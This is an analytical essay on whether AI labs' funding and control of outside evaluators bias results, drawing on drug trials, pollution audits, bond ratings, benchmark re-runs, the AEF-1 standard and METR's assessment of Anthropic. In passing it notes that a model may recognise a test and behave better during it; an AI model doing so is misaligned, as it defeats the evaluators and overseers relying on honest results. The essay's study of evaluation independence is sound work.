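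Apollo's terms on publication are better than those of the summer pilot. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's two reports, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Transluce is more restricted, since it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

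Apollo can publish what it learns from interviews with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but the public may never learn what an employee said.

Apollo also has limits on whom it can talk to. According to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance, and the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. An employee therefore can't use this channel to report a problem quietly, though such an employee may know things the approved contacts don't.

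Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. It is hard to call this employee-like access. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than the one METR had proposed. Mowshowitz noted that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, but he welcomed the programme as a first step with credible partners.

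The three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed said the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise". Mikita Balesni recalled auditors negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week, and had asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Both men have a grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms support their main point.

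OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list and can request formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said that the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Labs also worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to competitors, which is reasonable in a small field where people change jobs often. That worry can justify OpenAI-issued devices and some redactions, but it is a weaker reason to stop staff from raising safety concerns with people OpenAI has already let into the building.

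### How Anthropic's arrangements compare

Anthropic has promised Faculty wider access than OpenAI has given its four assessors. But Faculty is a paid contractor, and an unfavourable report could hurt its parent company, Accenture, and its own contract with Anthropic.

METR, which takes no fees from labs, assessed Anthropic in November. It is in a better position than a contractor to publish an unwelcome finding, if its agreement with Anthropic allows it.

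## Does it change the result when the tested company pays?

A paid contractor such as Faculty has more reason than METR to soften a report, but that doesn't show contractors do it. Companies in medicine, pollution control and finance were paying for tests of themselves long before AI labs were, and researchers have measured how much the payment affects the results.

### How money could reach a result

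The argument that payment biases results depends on four assumptions. The company prefers some results to others. It can reward an evaluator for results it likes, for example with another contract. The evaluator makes choices that can change what the public reads. Nobody checks those choices closely enough to deter the evaluator from flattering the company. If all four are true, sponsored results should favour the sponsor on average, though many will be accurate.

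Few people would dispute that labs prefer high scores. The premise about rewards is weaker if the evaluator has other income, or if, as OpenAI promises, the fee doesn't depend on the result. But even with a fixed fee, the evaluator may hope for another contract. Automatic marking leaves the evaluator fewer choices, but somebody still picks the questions, the harness and the number of attempts. Arena argues in its defence that customers would leave a ranking they didn't trust, which challenges the last premise, at least for favours customers could notice.

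Payment can affect a result in four ways. Northmoor might choose a test it expects its model to do well on, paying Junction for railway problems because Northmoor's engineers already know the model is good at timetables. It might influence the design, for instance by asking Junction to allow ten attempts at each problem, which helps a model whose answers vary a lot. Junction might read the results generously, by accepting a timetable that is nearly right or by calling a two-point lead a breakthrough. And if the results are poor, Northmoor or Junction might withhold them.

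Most of this can happen without dishonesty. A company that believes in its model will naturally test it on what it does well, and people often disagree in good faith about what makes a test fair. They may also read results generously without noticing. Withholding results is harder to excuse because it misleads anyone who thinks they have seen them all. Every published number can still be true, though, so an evaluator's assurance that it never changes a score only partly addresses the concern.

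### Drug trials

Medicine has the most evidence on this question. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies found the product effective 1.27 times as often as the others (margin of error 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of 100 other studies found a product effective, about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would.

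Sponsored studies also reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often as other studies, and their conclusions agreed with their own results less often. This is what one would expect if authors were interpreting their results generously, though the reviewers rated the evidence on conclusions as low in quality. The reviewers had only four papers on harmful side effects, too few to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

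By the usual standards, the sponsored studies were no worse than the others. The reviewers found no difference in how researchers assigned patients to treatments or kept track of them afterwards. Sponsored studies more often had satisfactory blinding, meaning that people in the trial didn't know who was getting which treatment. The bias must therefore come from something the standard checks miss.

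Withheld studies could produce a gap of this size. Suppose a company runs 20 honest trials of a drug that is no better than its rivals, and 10 favour the drug by chance. If the company publishes 9 of those 10 but only 5 of the other 10, 9 of the 14 published trials, or 64%, favour its drug. A reader could not detect this bias from the 14 reports alone.

A more innocent explanation is that companies know which of their drugs are good and pay to test those. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, accounted for this by comparing trials that tested the same antidepressants and antipsychotics against the same alternatives but had different funders. For example, Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that its maker, Wyeth, paid for, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when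 its maker sponsored the trial, and its chance of being the most effective drug in the trial rose from 39% to 67%.

The drugs were the same, so the difference had to come from how researchers ran the trials or which trials they published. Oostrom found that trials with different funders had similar doses, lengths and patients, and that adjusting for these hardly changed the estimate. But much of the effect disappeared when the analysis included unpublished trials. Sponsors were more likely to publish trials in which their drug did well, and this bias could explain most of the effect.

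The effect was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to publish only trials that had been publicly registered in advance. Attitudes to openness were changing at the same time, so registration may not explain the whole decrease.

AI labs can withhold results at least as easily as drug companies could. Trial registration worked partly because companies wanted to publish their trials in good journals, whereas a lab can put its scores in a launch post without an editor's permission. Oostrom also found that companies tend to pick weaker drugs for comparison, which is like a lab leaving a rival's newest model out of its table.

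The 49% figure doesn't apply to AI. In a drug trial, patients vary so much that chance alone produces some good results and some bad ones for a company to choose from. A model that solves 40 of 41 problems will probably do about as well on a second attempt, so the company has fewer lucky results to choose from. AI tests are closer to drug trials when the leading models are only a point or two apart, as they often are. Outsiders can also repeat an AI test more cheaply. A late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average, while the most expensive of Astra's runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $50,000.

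### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The drug studies compare trials that companies chose to fund with trials they didn't. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential have to hire and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions. With the state regulator's help, the researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 such plants to a different system for two years.

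Under the new system, plants no longer picked their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

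The engineers also repeated measurements at some of the plants that had kept the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of those plants' readings for particles in boiler smoke were over the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% were. Auditors had put 73% of the readings in a narrow band just below the limit, where the engineers found only 19%. Plants were paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit that should have cost around 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type, so some auditors probably hadn't taken all the measurements.

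Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring better auditors. Plants in the new system also later polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to receive accurate reports.

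The experiment doesn't show how much of this came from changing who paid, because the researchers introduced the changes together. They argue that each part needed the others. A lenient auditor would keep getting work if plants could still choose their auditors, even with occasional checks, and a plant could pay an assigned auditor on the side if nobody checked. Proposals to have someone other than the lab pay AI evaluators might therefore achieve much less than the Gujarat reform did if they don't include repeat measurements.

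Like the plants under the old system, many labs choose their evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that they can also strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that needs inside access. But an AI evaluator would find it harder to invent results, because a computer program marks many benchmark answers and the evaluator can keep the model's replies for others to inspect. The risk is probably greater when an evaluator has to judge whether a lab's safeguards are good enough. That judgement can decide whether a product goes on sale, and often only the lab and the evaluator have seen the evidence.

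Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Their own results are more encouraging, since the same audit firms became much more accurate when their incentives changed. But auditors under both systems arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could have turned on its filters for the day. An AI model that recognises a test and behaves better during it causes the same problem, whoever pays the evaluator.

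### Bond ratings

AI evaluators often have to choose between independence and access, and credit rating agencies have faced a similar choice. These agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but Moody's began charging the rated companies in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did so in 1974.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P began charging the companies that issued them, four years after Moody's had. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until they matched Moody's. The rise was about a fifth of a rating category on average, and it occurred only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. It saved issuers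 an average of $51,000 a year in interest, in 1974 dollars.

General economic conditions would have affected both agencies, so the change in payment is the most likely cause of the rise. The new ratings weren't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after the switch, agencies paid by issuers became better and quicker at predicting defaults than agencies paid by investors. It attributes this to the additional private information an agency gets through a contract with the issuer. On this view, the old ratings were too low because the agencies knew less.

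Later comparisons don't clearly favour either system. Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P, which issuers pay, was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, which investors pay. Fitch, which issuers also pay, was less strict than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes preliminary evidence that raters paid by investors lean towards what those clients want, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors who might object. Changing who pays may only change the direction of the bias.

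Private information also matters in AI safety testing. METR and Redwood could find weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring only because OpenAI gave them access. An evaluator with no ties to the lab would have had to wait for the public model and might have missed the weaknesses. For capability benchmarks, private access matters less after launch, when anyone can pay to test the model.

Credit ratings are also opinions, whereas most benchmark scores are counts of correct answers, so leniency affects the score less. But researchers can eventually check a rating by seeing whether the company defaults. There is no equally clear test of whether a model was as capable as its score suggested.

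### Developers' scores and outside re-runs

Researchers could make the same kind of comparison in AI if two evaluators tested the same models over several years and one of them began taking labs' money partway through. Single cases, such as the low Grok 4 score that Epoch published after xAI had paid for the test, are weak evidence of how payment affects results in general.

Comparisons of labs' own scores with outside re-runs are easier to make. They don't measure the effect of paying an evaluator, because the lab does the testing itself, but they do show how much a score can change when the company loses control of the test. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, retested 25 models on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They used one set of instructions and the same five worked examples per subject for nearly every model, and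 published every question and reply. These are six of their results:

| Model | Maker | Maker's score | Outside re-run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | Anthropic | 78.5% | 73.5% | −5.0 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 86.4% | 82.4% | −4.0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Google | 71.8% | 70.0% | −1.8 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral AI | 60.1% | 56.6% | −3.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | 79.5% | 79.3% | −0.2 |
| Gemma 7B | Google | 64.3% | 66.1% | +1.8 |

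Eight of the 25 were closed models, which outsiders could use only through the company's own service. All eight scored lower in the re-run than their makers had claimed, by 3.1 points on average. Of the 17 open-weight models, 13 scored higher than claimed, and the average difference was a gain of half a point.

Makers of open models want good scores too, so a wish to look good can't be the whole explanation. Google's own results differ, with Gemini losing 1.8 points and Gemma gaining 1.8. But claims about a model that people can download are easy to check, which may encourage the company to be careful. The pattern would then fit the argument about payment, because bias should be larger where checking is harder.

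Technical differences could also explain much of the gap. The published scores for GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 came from internal versions that outsiders could not use. Claude 2 accepted requests only in Anthropic's own format, and Claude 3 tended to reply in full sentences when the test expected a single letter. Mai and Liang had to adjust their instructions for both.

Outsiders can also disagree with each other. Mai and Liang's score of 70.0% for Google's Gemini model on MMLU was 1.8 points below Google's own figure, but almost five points above the 65.2% that another group had measured. In an earlier dispute, Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced differences in the scores of Meta's LLaMA models not to who ran the test but to the programs used to run MMLU, which ask and mark the questions in different ways.

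Labs can also mislead without reporting a false score. Google announced that Gemini Ultra scored 90.0% on MMLU, compared with the 86.4% OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. But Gemini's score came from an elaborate method in which the model reasons before answering, while GPT-4's came from the ordinary method. With the ordinary method, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below GPT-4.

These models are now old, and labs have since moved to harder tests with more complicated harnesses, so the size of the gaps has probably changed. Recent results are mixed. o3's two FrontierMath scores were far apart, and Artificial Analysis's DeepSWE score for Astra was several points below OpenAI's, but its score for GPT-5.6 Sol almost matched OpenAI's. If OpenAI habitually inflated its scores, the gaps for both Astra and Sol should have been large.

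### Can an outside score be too low?

Labs reply that they know best how to get full performance from their models, so a lower outside score may reflect the outsider's inexperience. They are sometimes clearly right. If Mai and Liang had not told Claude 3 to answer with one letter, it would have lost marks on questions it could answer. OpenAI made the same kind of objection to ARC Prize's Standard harness.

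Doses and patients were similar whoever funded the drug trials, so better use of the drug explains little of the sponsorship effect, even though companies presumably know the best dose for their own drugs. The argument that a company gets better results because it knows its own product is stronger in AI, where the set-up often differs between the two tests and can change the score substantially.

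The lab's expertise also tends to help only its own model. Google's engineers knew how to get the most out of Gemini Ultra, but GPT-4 got no similar help in the comparison. To compare models fairly, a lab would have to put as much effort into its rivals' models as into its own, and it has little reason to.

A lab can share its expertise, however, by giving an outsider its full instructions. If the outsider reproduces the score, the earlier gap came from the set-up, and customers who follow the same instructions can expect similar performance. If the outsider still scores lower, the lab may have used a different version of the model, used more computing power than customers can buy, or had a lucky run. Mai and Liang complained that many developers didn't publish enough detail for anyone to try this.

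A lab wants the highest score it can get in mathematics, but a high score for hacking or weapons knowledge may oblige it to restrict the model. In tests of dangerous abilities, it therefore has a commercial reason to settle for a set-up that doesn't bring out everything the model can do. The lab still knows best how to bring out those abilities, but an outsider can't assume that it has used all it knows.

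## Which rules protect an evaluator's independence?

AEF-1, a voluntary standard that the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025, is the most detailed attempt to stop labs from influencing outside evaluators. It sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. The Forum's founding members include METR, Transluce, SecureBio and the research institute RAND. Dave and colleagues report that the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models, has endorsed key provisions of the standard.

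### What AEF-1 requires

Several of the conditions concern access. As Adan and colleagues summarise them, evaluators must at least be able to send the model any request, and ideally also examine its inner workings. They need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. They must also control what they test, how they test it and how they present the results. If Northmoor let Junction ask only questions that Northmoor had approved, the evaluation would fail the standard even if Junction marked every answer honestly.

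Evaluators often get less time than AEF-1's minimum of 20 business days. SecureBio got a fifth of that with OpenAI's Astra and had to reduce the scope of its assessment. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Fourteen days include only ten business days, half of AEF-1's minimum.

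Under section 2.2, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. A fee that rose with the model's score would be hard to reconcile with this rule. A fixed fee seems acceptable, because Transluce designed its own policy to fit the standard, and that policy allows paid evaluations. So Northmoor could probably pay Junction a flat $200,000, even if both sides knew Junction would get another contract only after a good score.

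Section 2.3 requires evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it. Transluce bars people from evaluating a developer if they work for it, or if they, their spouse or a dependant have a significant financial interest in it. It may let people with smaller conflicts take part but have others check their work more closely.

Section 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose conflicts relevant to the evaluation, including any stake that one of the developer's competitors holds in the evaluator. They answer a checklist, which they can publish with the report. One question is whether any evaluation staff also work for the developer or a direct competitor. The checklist may be the most useful part of the standard for readers, who know about SecureBio's four days only because SecureBio disclosed them.

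AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time. Adan and colleagues point out that it assumes the evaluator already has enough access to be judged.

### How four organisations' rules compare

Transluce's entries in the table below come from its independence policy. The entries for Epoch AI, ARC Prize and Arena come from testing policies, contract terms and statements about particular tests, so they are less complete.

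| Organisation | May it take lab money? | Does it say so? | Can a lab block publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce | Yes, including fees, though it had done no paid evaluations by November 2026 | Yes: the yearly share of its revenue, and any payment for a particular evaluation | Not by funding it: Transluce refuses money that gives the funder editorial control |
| Epoch AI | Yes: OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and xAI paid for tests of Grok 4 | Yes, since it apologised over FrontierMath | Not in those two cases: Epoch could publish the scores |
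| ARC Prize | It accepts free computing | It did not say who paid for Astra's runs | Donors get no control over the tests |
| Arena | Yes: it sells evaluations to labs | It names some customers, but not how much of its revenue comes from labs | Yes for unreleased versions, which a lab may withdraw; no for public models |

All four evaluators can accept some form of support from the labs they test, so they differ mainly in disclosure and control. Arena's rule on unreleased versions is the weakest of these protections.

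Transluce's policy is the strictest, but it defines funding as donations or revenue, which leaves out computing credits and access to models. Transluce must disclose credits, but its ban on editorial control covers only funding. OpenAI can therefore let Transluce study its alignment tests on condition that Transluce publishes nothing about models used only inside OpenAI. The policy would forbid Transluce from accepting a donation on those terms.

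### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's report on Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, shows how these rules work in practice. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. If AI greatly speeds up the development of its successors, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them.

METR's staff worked on the assessment at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, nearly three times as long as AEF-1's 20 business days. Anthropic gave them data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones, and let them interview employees. METR takes no payment for such assessments.

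The main finding was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the pace was 1.9 times as fast, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this figure was uncertain. If the pace had exactly doubled, from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase.

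METR discounted some of Anthropic's evidence. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, since people had answered quickly and one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. METR also warned that the benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this conclusion.

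Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. An outsider without access could not have made that correction.

uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces part of METR's report in German, in which METR also explains how the process limited the report. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether the findings depended on the removed material. Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR included a table of the key evidence it could and could not discuss, and admitted that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

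Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a sensible reason to withhold technical methods, but readers still cannot tell how much of the missing evidence was dangerous and how much was merely useful to competitors.

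It is hard to say which result Anthropic would have preferred. Its chief executive had called for a slowdown while METR was at work, so a report that Anthropic was speeding up was awkward. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might like to hear that its research was moving twice as fast.

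An earlier review is better evidence that METR can criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) argued publicly that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Anthropic still gave METR extensive access three months later, so an evaluator does not always lose access after criticising a lab. But METR is unusually well known, and a smaller organisation might not get the same treatment.

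### Bak-Coleman's objections to AEF-1

After Joe Bak-Coleman published his first essay on the evaluators' ties to donors and labs, people involved in the Forum referred him to AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he argues that the standard has large loopholes and ignores decades of work on conflicts of interest in other fields.

His clearest example comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the report recorded "No" under simultaneous employment. That was correct, because the evaluator did not yet work there. But a person who hopes to be hired has an obvious reason to avoid offending the employer, perhaps a stronger one than someone who left the company years ago.

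Bak-Coleman cites METR's own process disclosures as his source for the talks, so METR appears to have told its readers about them. He objects to the checklist, which would have let a less candid evaluator keep quiet. The same checklist question also misses former employees and consultants. He cites one researcher who had consulted for OpenAI and later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating OpenAI's GPT-4o, and another who had recently left OpenAI for METR and worked on a report that covered OpenAI.

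Medical and scientific journals normally ask about the recent past as well as the present. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submitted the paper. Bak-Coleman adds that the conflict-of-interest policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors is about a page long, and AEF-1 is around 19. A journal editor can also refuse a paper if its author won't answer the journal's questions. The Forum lacks that power because evaluators can publish on their own websites.

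Bak-Coleman's second objection is that AEF-1 bars the tested company from controlling the evaluator but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. His example is Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, in which Anthropic invested in 2025. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't prevent the assessment. American heart associations are stricter with the experts who write their guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing product may discuss the affected recommendations but can't vote on them.

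This complaint is weaker than the one about job talks. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that nothing suggests Anthropic controls Goodfire, and a small stake is very different from control. But Goodfire should say whether the stake exists, because readers might otherwise assume its findings about OpenAI come from a neutral party.

He also thinks AEF-1 is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues, and about donors with shares in AI companies. In his invented example, an evaluator gives his shares to his sister before testing the company that issued them. Transluce's rule on financial interests would not prevent this either, because it covers spouses and dependants but not siblings. No rule can list every friendship that might matter, but evaluators can report such ties without being asked a specific question, as METR did earlier when it disclosed that some of its staff had close personal relationships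 with people at AI companies.

One defence of AEF-1 is that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the labs, as Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR. That is a good reason not to exclude everyone who has worked at a lab in the past four years, but it does not justify leaving those ties undisclosed, and the journals' 48-month rule is mainly about disclosure. The Forum could fix the problem by asking whether any evaluator has worked for the company, consulted for it or discussed a job with it in that time.

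Some of the Forum's members may agree. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose many authors include people from METR and Transluce, recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing. It also calls for standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors.

### Access on the lab's terms

Bak-Coleman's hardest objection to answer is that an evaluator may go easy on a lab to be invited back. A checklist can record past payments and current jobs, but not this motive, which the evaluator may not even be aware of.

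The problem became more important in autumn 2026, when labs began to let evaluators work inside their companies. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access at Anthropic. At the first level, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the second, they get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may remove some details. At the third, which only METR has reached, they have access similar to an employee's and can publish on much the same terms as at the second.

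Six METR employees have company equipment and office space under this arrangement, which is separate from the assessment of Anthropic's research speed. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks and incidents. It can require narrow cuts, but METR can publicly question a cut without revealing what it removed. Customer data, legally privileged information and model design are off limits.

SecureBio is on the first level and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio's usual rules give a developer no veto, but for this review it needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more freedom afterward. For now, readers can't assume that every SecureBio report appears on the same terms.

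The day before Anthropic announced these arrangements, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication of assessments, and that evaluators be open about cuts and limits on access. These terms are more specific than the call for "meaningfully independent" evaluators in the Forum's open letter on embedded evaluators. Support for common rules goes well beyond the Forum's members. In September more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in favour of standards for independent evaluation, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

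Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues against relying on access alone. An evaluator can spend months inside a lab and still publish little that anyone else can use. Kalkar and colleagues worry that if evaluations on the labs' terms become normal, they will mainly answer the labs' questions. Hospitals, for example, might want to know whether a model is safe to use with patients, but an embedded team studying research speed would not examine that.

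METR's assessment partly supports this argument and partly counters it. The public saw far less evidence than METR did, but it learned that an outside group with no fee at stake had seen the internal data and reached a conclusion different from the figure in Anthropic's system card. Without METR's access, the public would have had only Anthropic's account. Readers can't rerun such an assessment as they could a public benchmark, so its value depends on how far they trust METR, and METR's conflicts of interest matter more.

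### What the law and public commitments require

Only one of the American state laws on independent evaluation that Kalkar and colleagues list as enacted puts an obligation on the labs. Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly audits from 2028. Connecticut has started a pilot programme with up to five verification organisations, and Virginia is studying whether such organisations would be useful.

California adopted two laws in September 2026. SB 813 requires organisations seeking state approval to show expertise, independence and documented methods, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Jefferson Public Radio reported that the governor had also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether the state should require embedded evaluators and set standards for an adequate audit.

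The EU's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require it, according to NPR. The European AI Office's endorsement of AEF-1 may encourage labs to follow the standard, but does not make it legally binding.

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* points out that the labs' plans left open who would fund the evaluators, how much access they would get and whom they would report to. A lab could keep its promise by using a contractor that would not meet AEF-1.

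As Kalkar and colleagues and NPR describe them, these measures cover safety practices and auditors' qualifications, not the benchmark scores in a launch post. A lab could comply with all of them and still compare its new model, tested in one harness, with a rival's model tested in another. General laws against misleading advertising still apply, but a table of accurate, carefully chosen scores would be harder to challenge than a false one.

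Labs could also use the audits as advertising. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and uses the evaluator examined, not to a whole company or family of models. Otherwise Northmoor could pass an audit of Northmoor 3 and use the result to promote Northmoor 4.

### Who else could pay

Most reform proposals try to break the link between the lab's money and the evaluator's next job. Kalkar and colleagues separate the decision of how to collect the money from the decision of how to distribute it. The four main options handle these decisions differently.

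A levy would charge every large lab in proportion to its revenue. Suppose three labs have yearly revenues of $60 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion, and evaluations cost $50 million a year. A levy of 0.05% would cover this by charging them $30 million, $15 million and $5 million. No lab could reduce its bill by complaining about a bad report. The United States already charges listed companies a fee for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects their auditors, and *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar body for AI. But a levy needs a law or an agreement among rivals, and labs would probably lobby over the rate and who runs the fund. A levy would also do little to protect independence if each lab could still choose its evaluator.

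A regulator could stop labs from choosing their own evaluators by keeping a list of approved ones and assigning one to each lab, much as the researchers in Gujarat assigned pollution auditors. A lab could then no longer reward leniency with another contract. California's recognised organisations could eventually form such a list, though SB 813 doesn't provide for assigning them to labs. The main difficulty is that the world has only a few dozen evaluators, and few of them can test for both biological weapons and deception, so random assignment might send a lab the wrong specialists. The regulator would also have great influence over which risks evaluators study, and a government could use that influence for political ends.

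An insurer that covers the damage Northmoor 3 might cause has a financial reason to want accurate safety results, because it loses money when an evaluator overlooks a problem. But insurers have little data on AI accidents from which to set prices, and some have asked to exclude AI risks from their policies altogether. *Frontier AI Auditing* urges governments to settle those requests quickly. An insurer would have no reason to publish what it learned, and little interest in a lab's mathematics scores. No private insurer could cover the worst disasters that safety evaluators worry about.

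Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* recommends Germany's TÜV as a model. These technical inspection associations began by inspecting steam boilers, and the article argues that AI should have similar trusted institutions before its first disaster. TÜV shows that private inspectors can build a reputation that lasts for generations. But the businesses it inspects usually pay for the inspections, so the model alone does not remove the conflict of interest.

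Public institutes such as the UK's AISI avoid fees. They can handle secret information about weapons, and AISI has published unwelcome findings about OpenAI's models. But taxpayers have to fund them, and Kalkar and colleagues are looking for a system that would not burden taxpayers. Governments may also want to help their national AI companies or avoid embarrassing an ally. AISI also depends on the labs for early access. A legal right to test models before they go on sale would solve that problem, but it would also let the government delay a product.

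## How much weight should a reader give a sponsored result?

Most of these proposals would take years to put in place, and until then readers have to judge sponsored results one at a time. Eight questions cover most of what can go wrong. Readers can often answer the first few from the launch post and its footnotes, but the later ones may take a search or an email to the lab.

1. Who ran the test? A lab that runs a test itself chooses the settings and can try again if it dislikes the result.
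2. Who owns the questions, and who has seen them? A lab that has the questions can train on similar ones, and a lab that has the answers can do more. A holdout set helps only if somebody reports the score on it separately.
3. Which harness and settings produced the score? GPT-6 Astra got 62.7% and 99.9% on the same games in two harnesses. A comparison is fair only if the rival model had an equally good set-up.
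4. Was the tested model the one on sale? The 25% that made o3 famous on FrontierMath came from a set-up that customers could not buy.
5. How many attempts or versions did the lab try? On Arena, picking the best of 27 equally good versions can add about 20 points by luck.
6. Which results are missing? A lab can leave out tests, rival models or whole subjects, and accurate numbers can then mislead.
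7. Who could have stopped publication? If the lab had a veto, readers would probably never have seen a bad result, so a good one tells them less.
8. Has anyone repeated it? A second tester can expose a lucky run or a marking error that no amount of disclosure would reveal.

It can be hard to tell whether the tested model is the one on sale, especially if the model is open-weight, because many companies host and sell access to such models. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes tests by Epoch AI in which the open-weight model GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on a set of hard science questions through some hosts and below 40% through others. Some hosts cut answers short or set a lower limit on answer length than they advertised. Epoch also found that hosts tend to serve new models worse than established ones, so a launch-day score can be too low.

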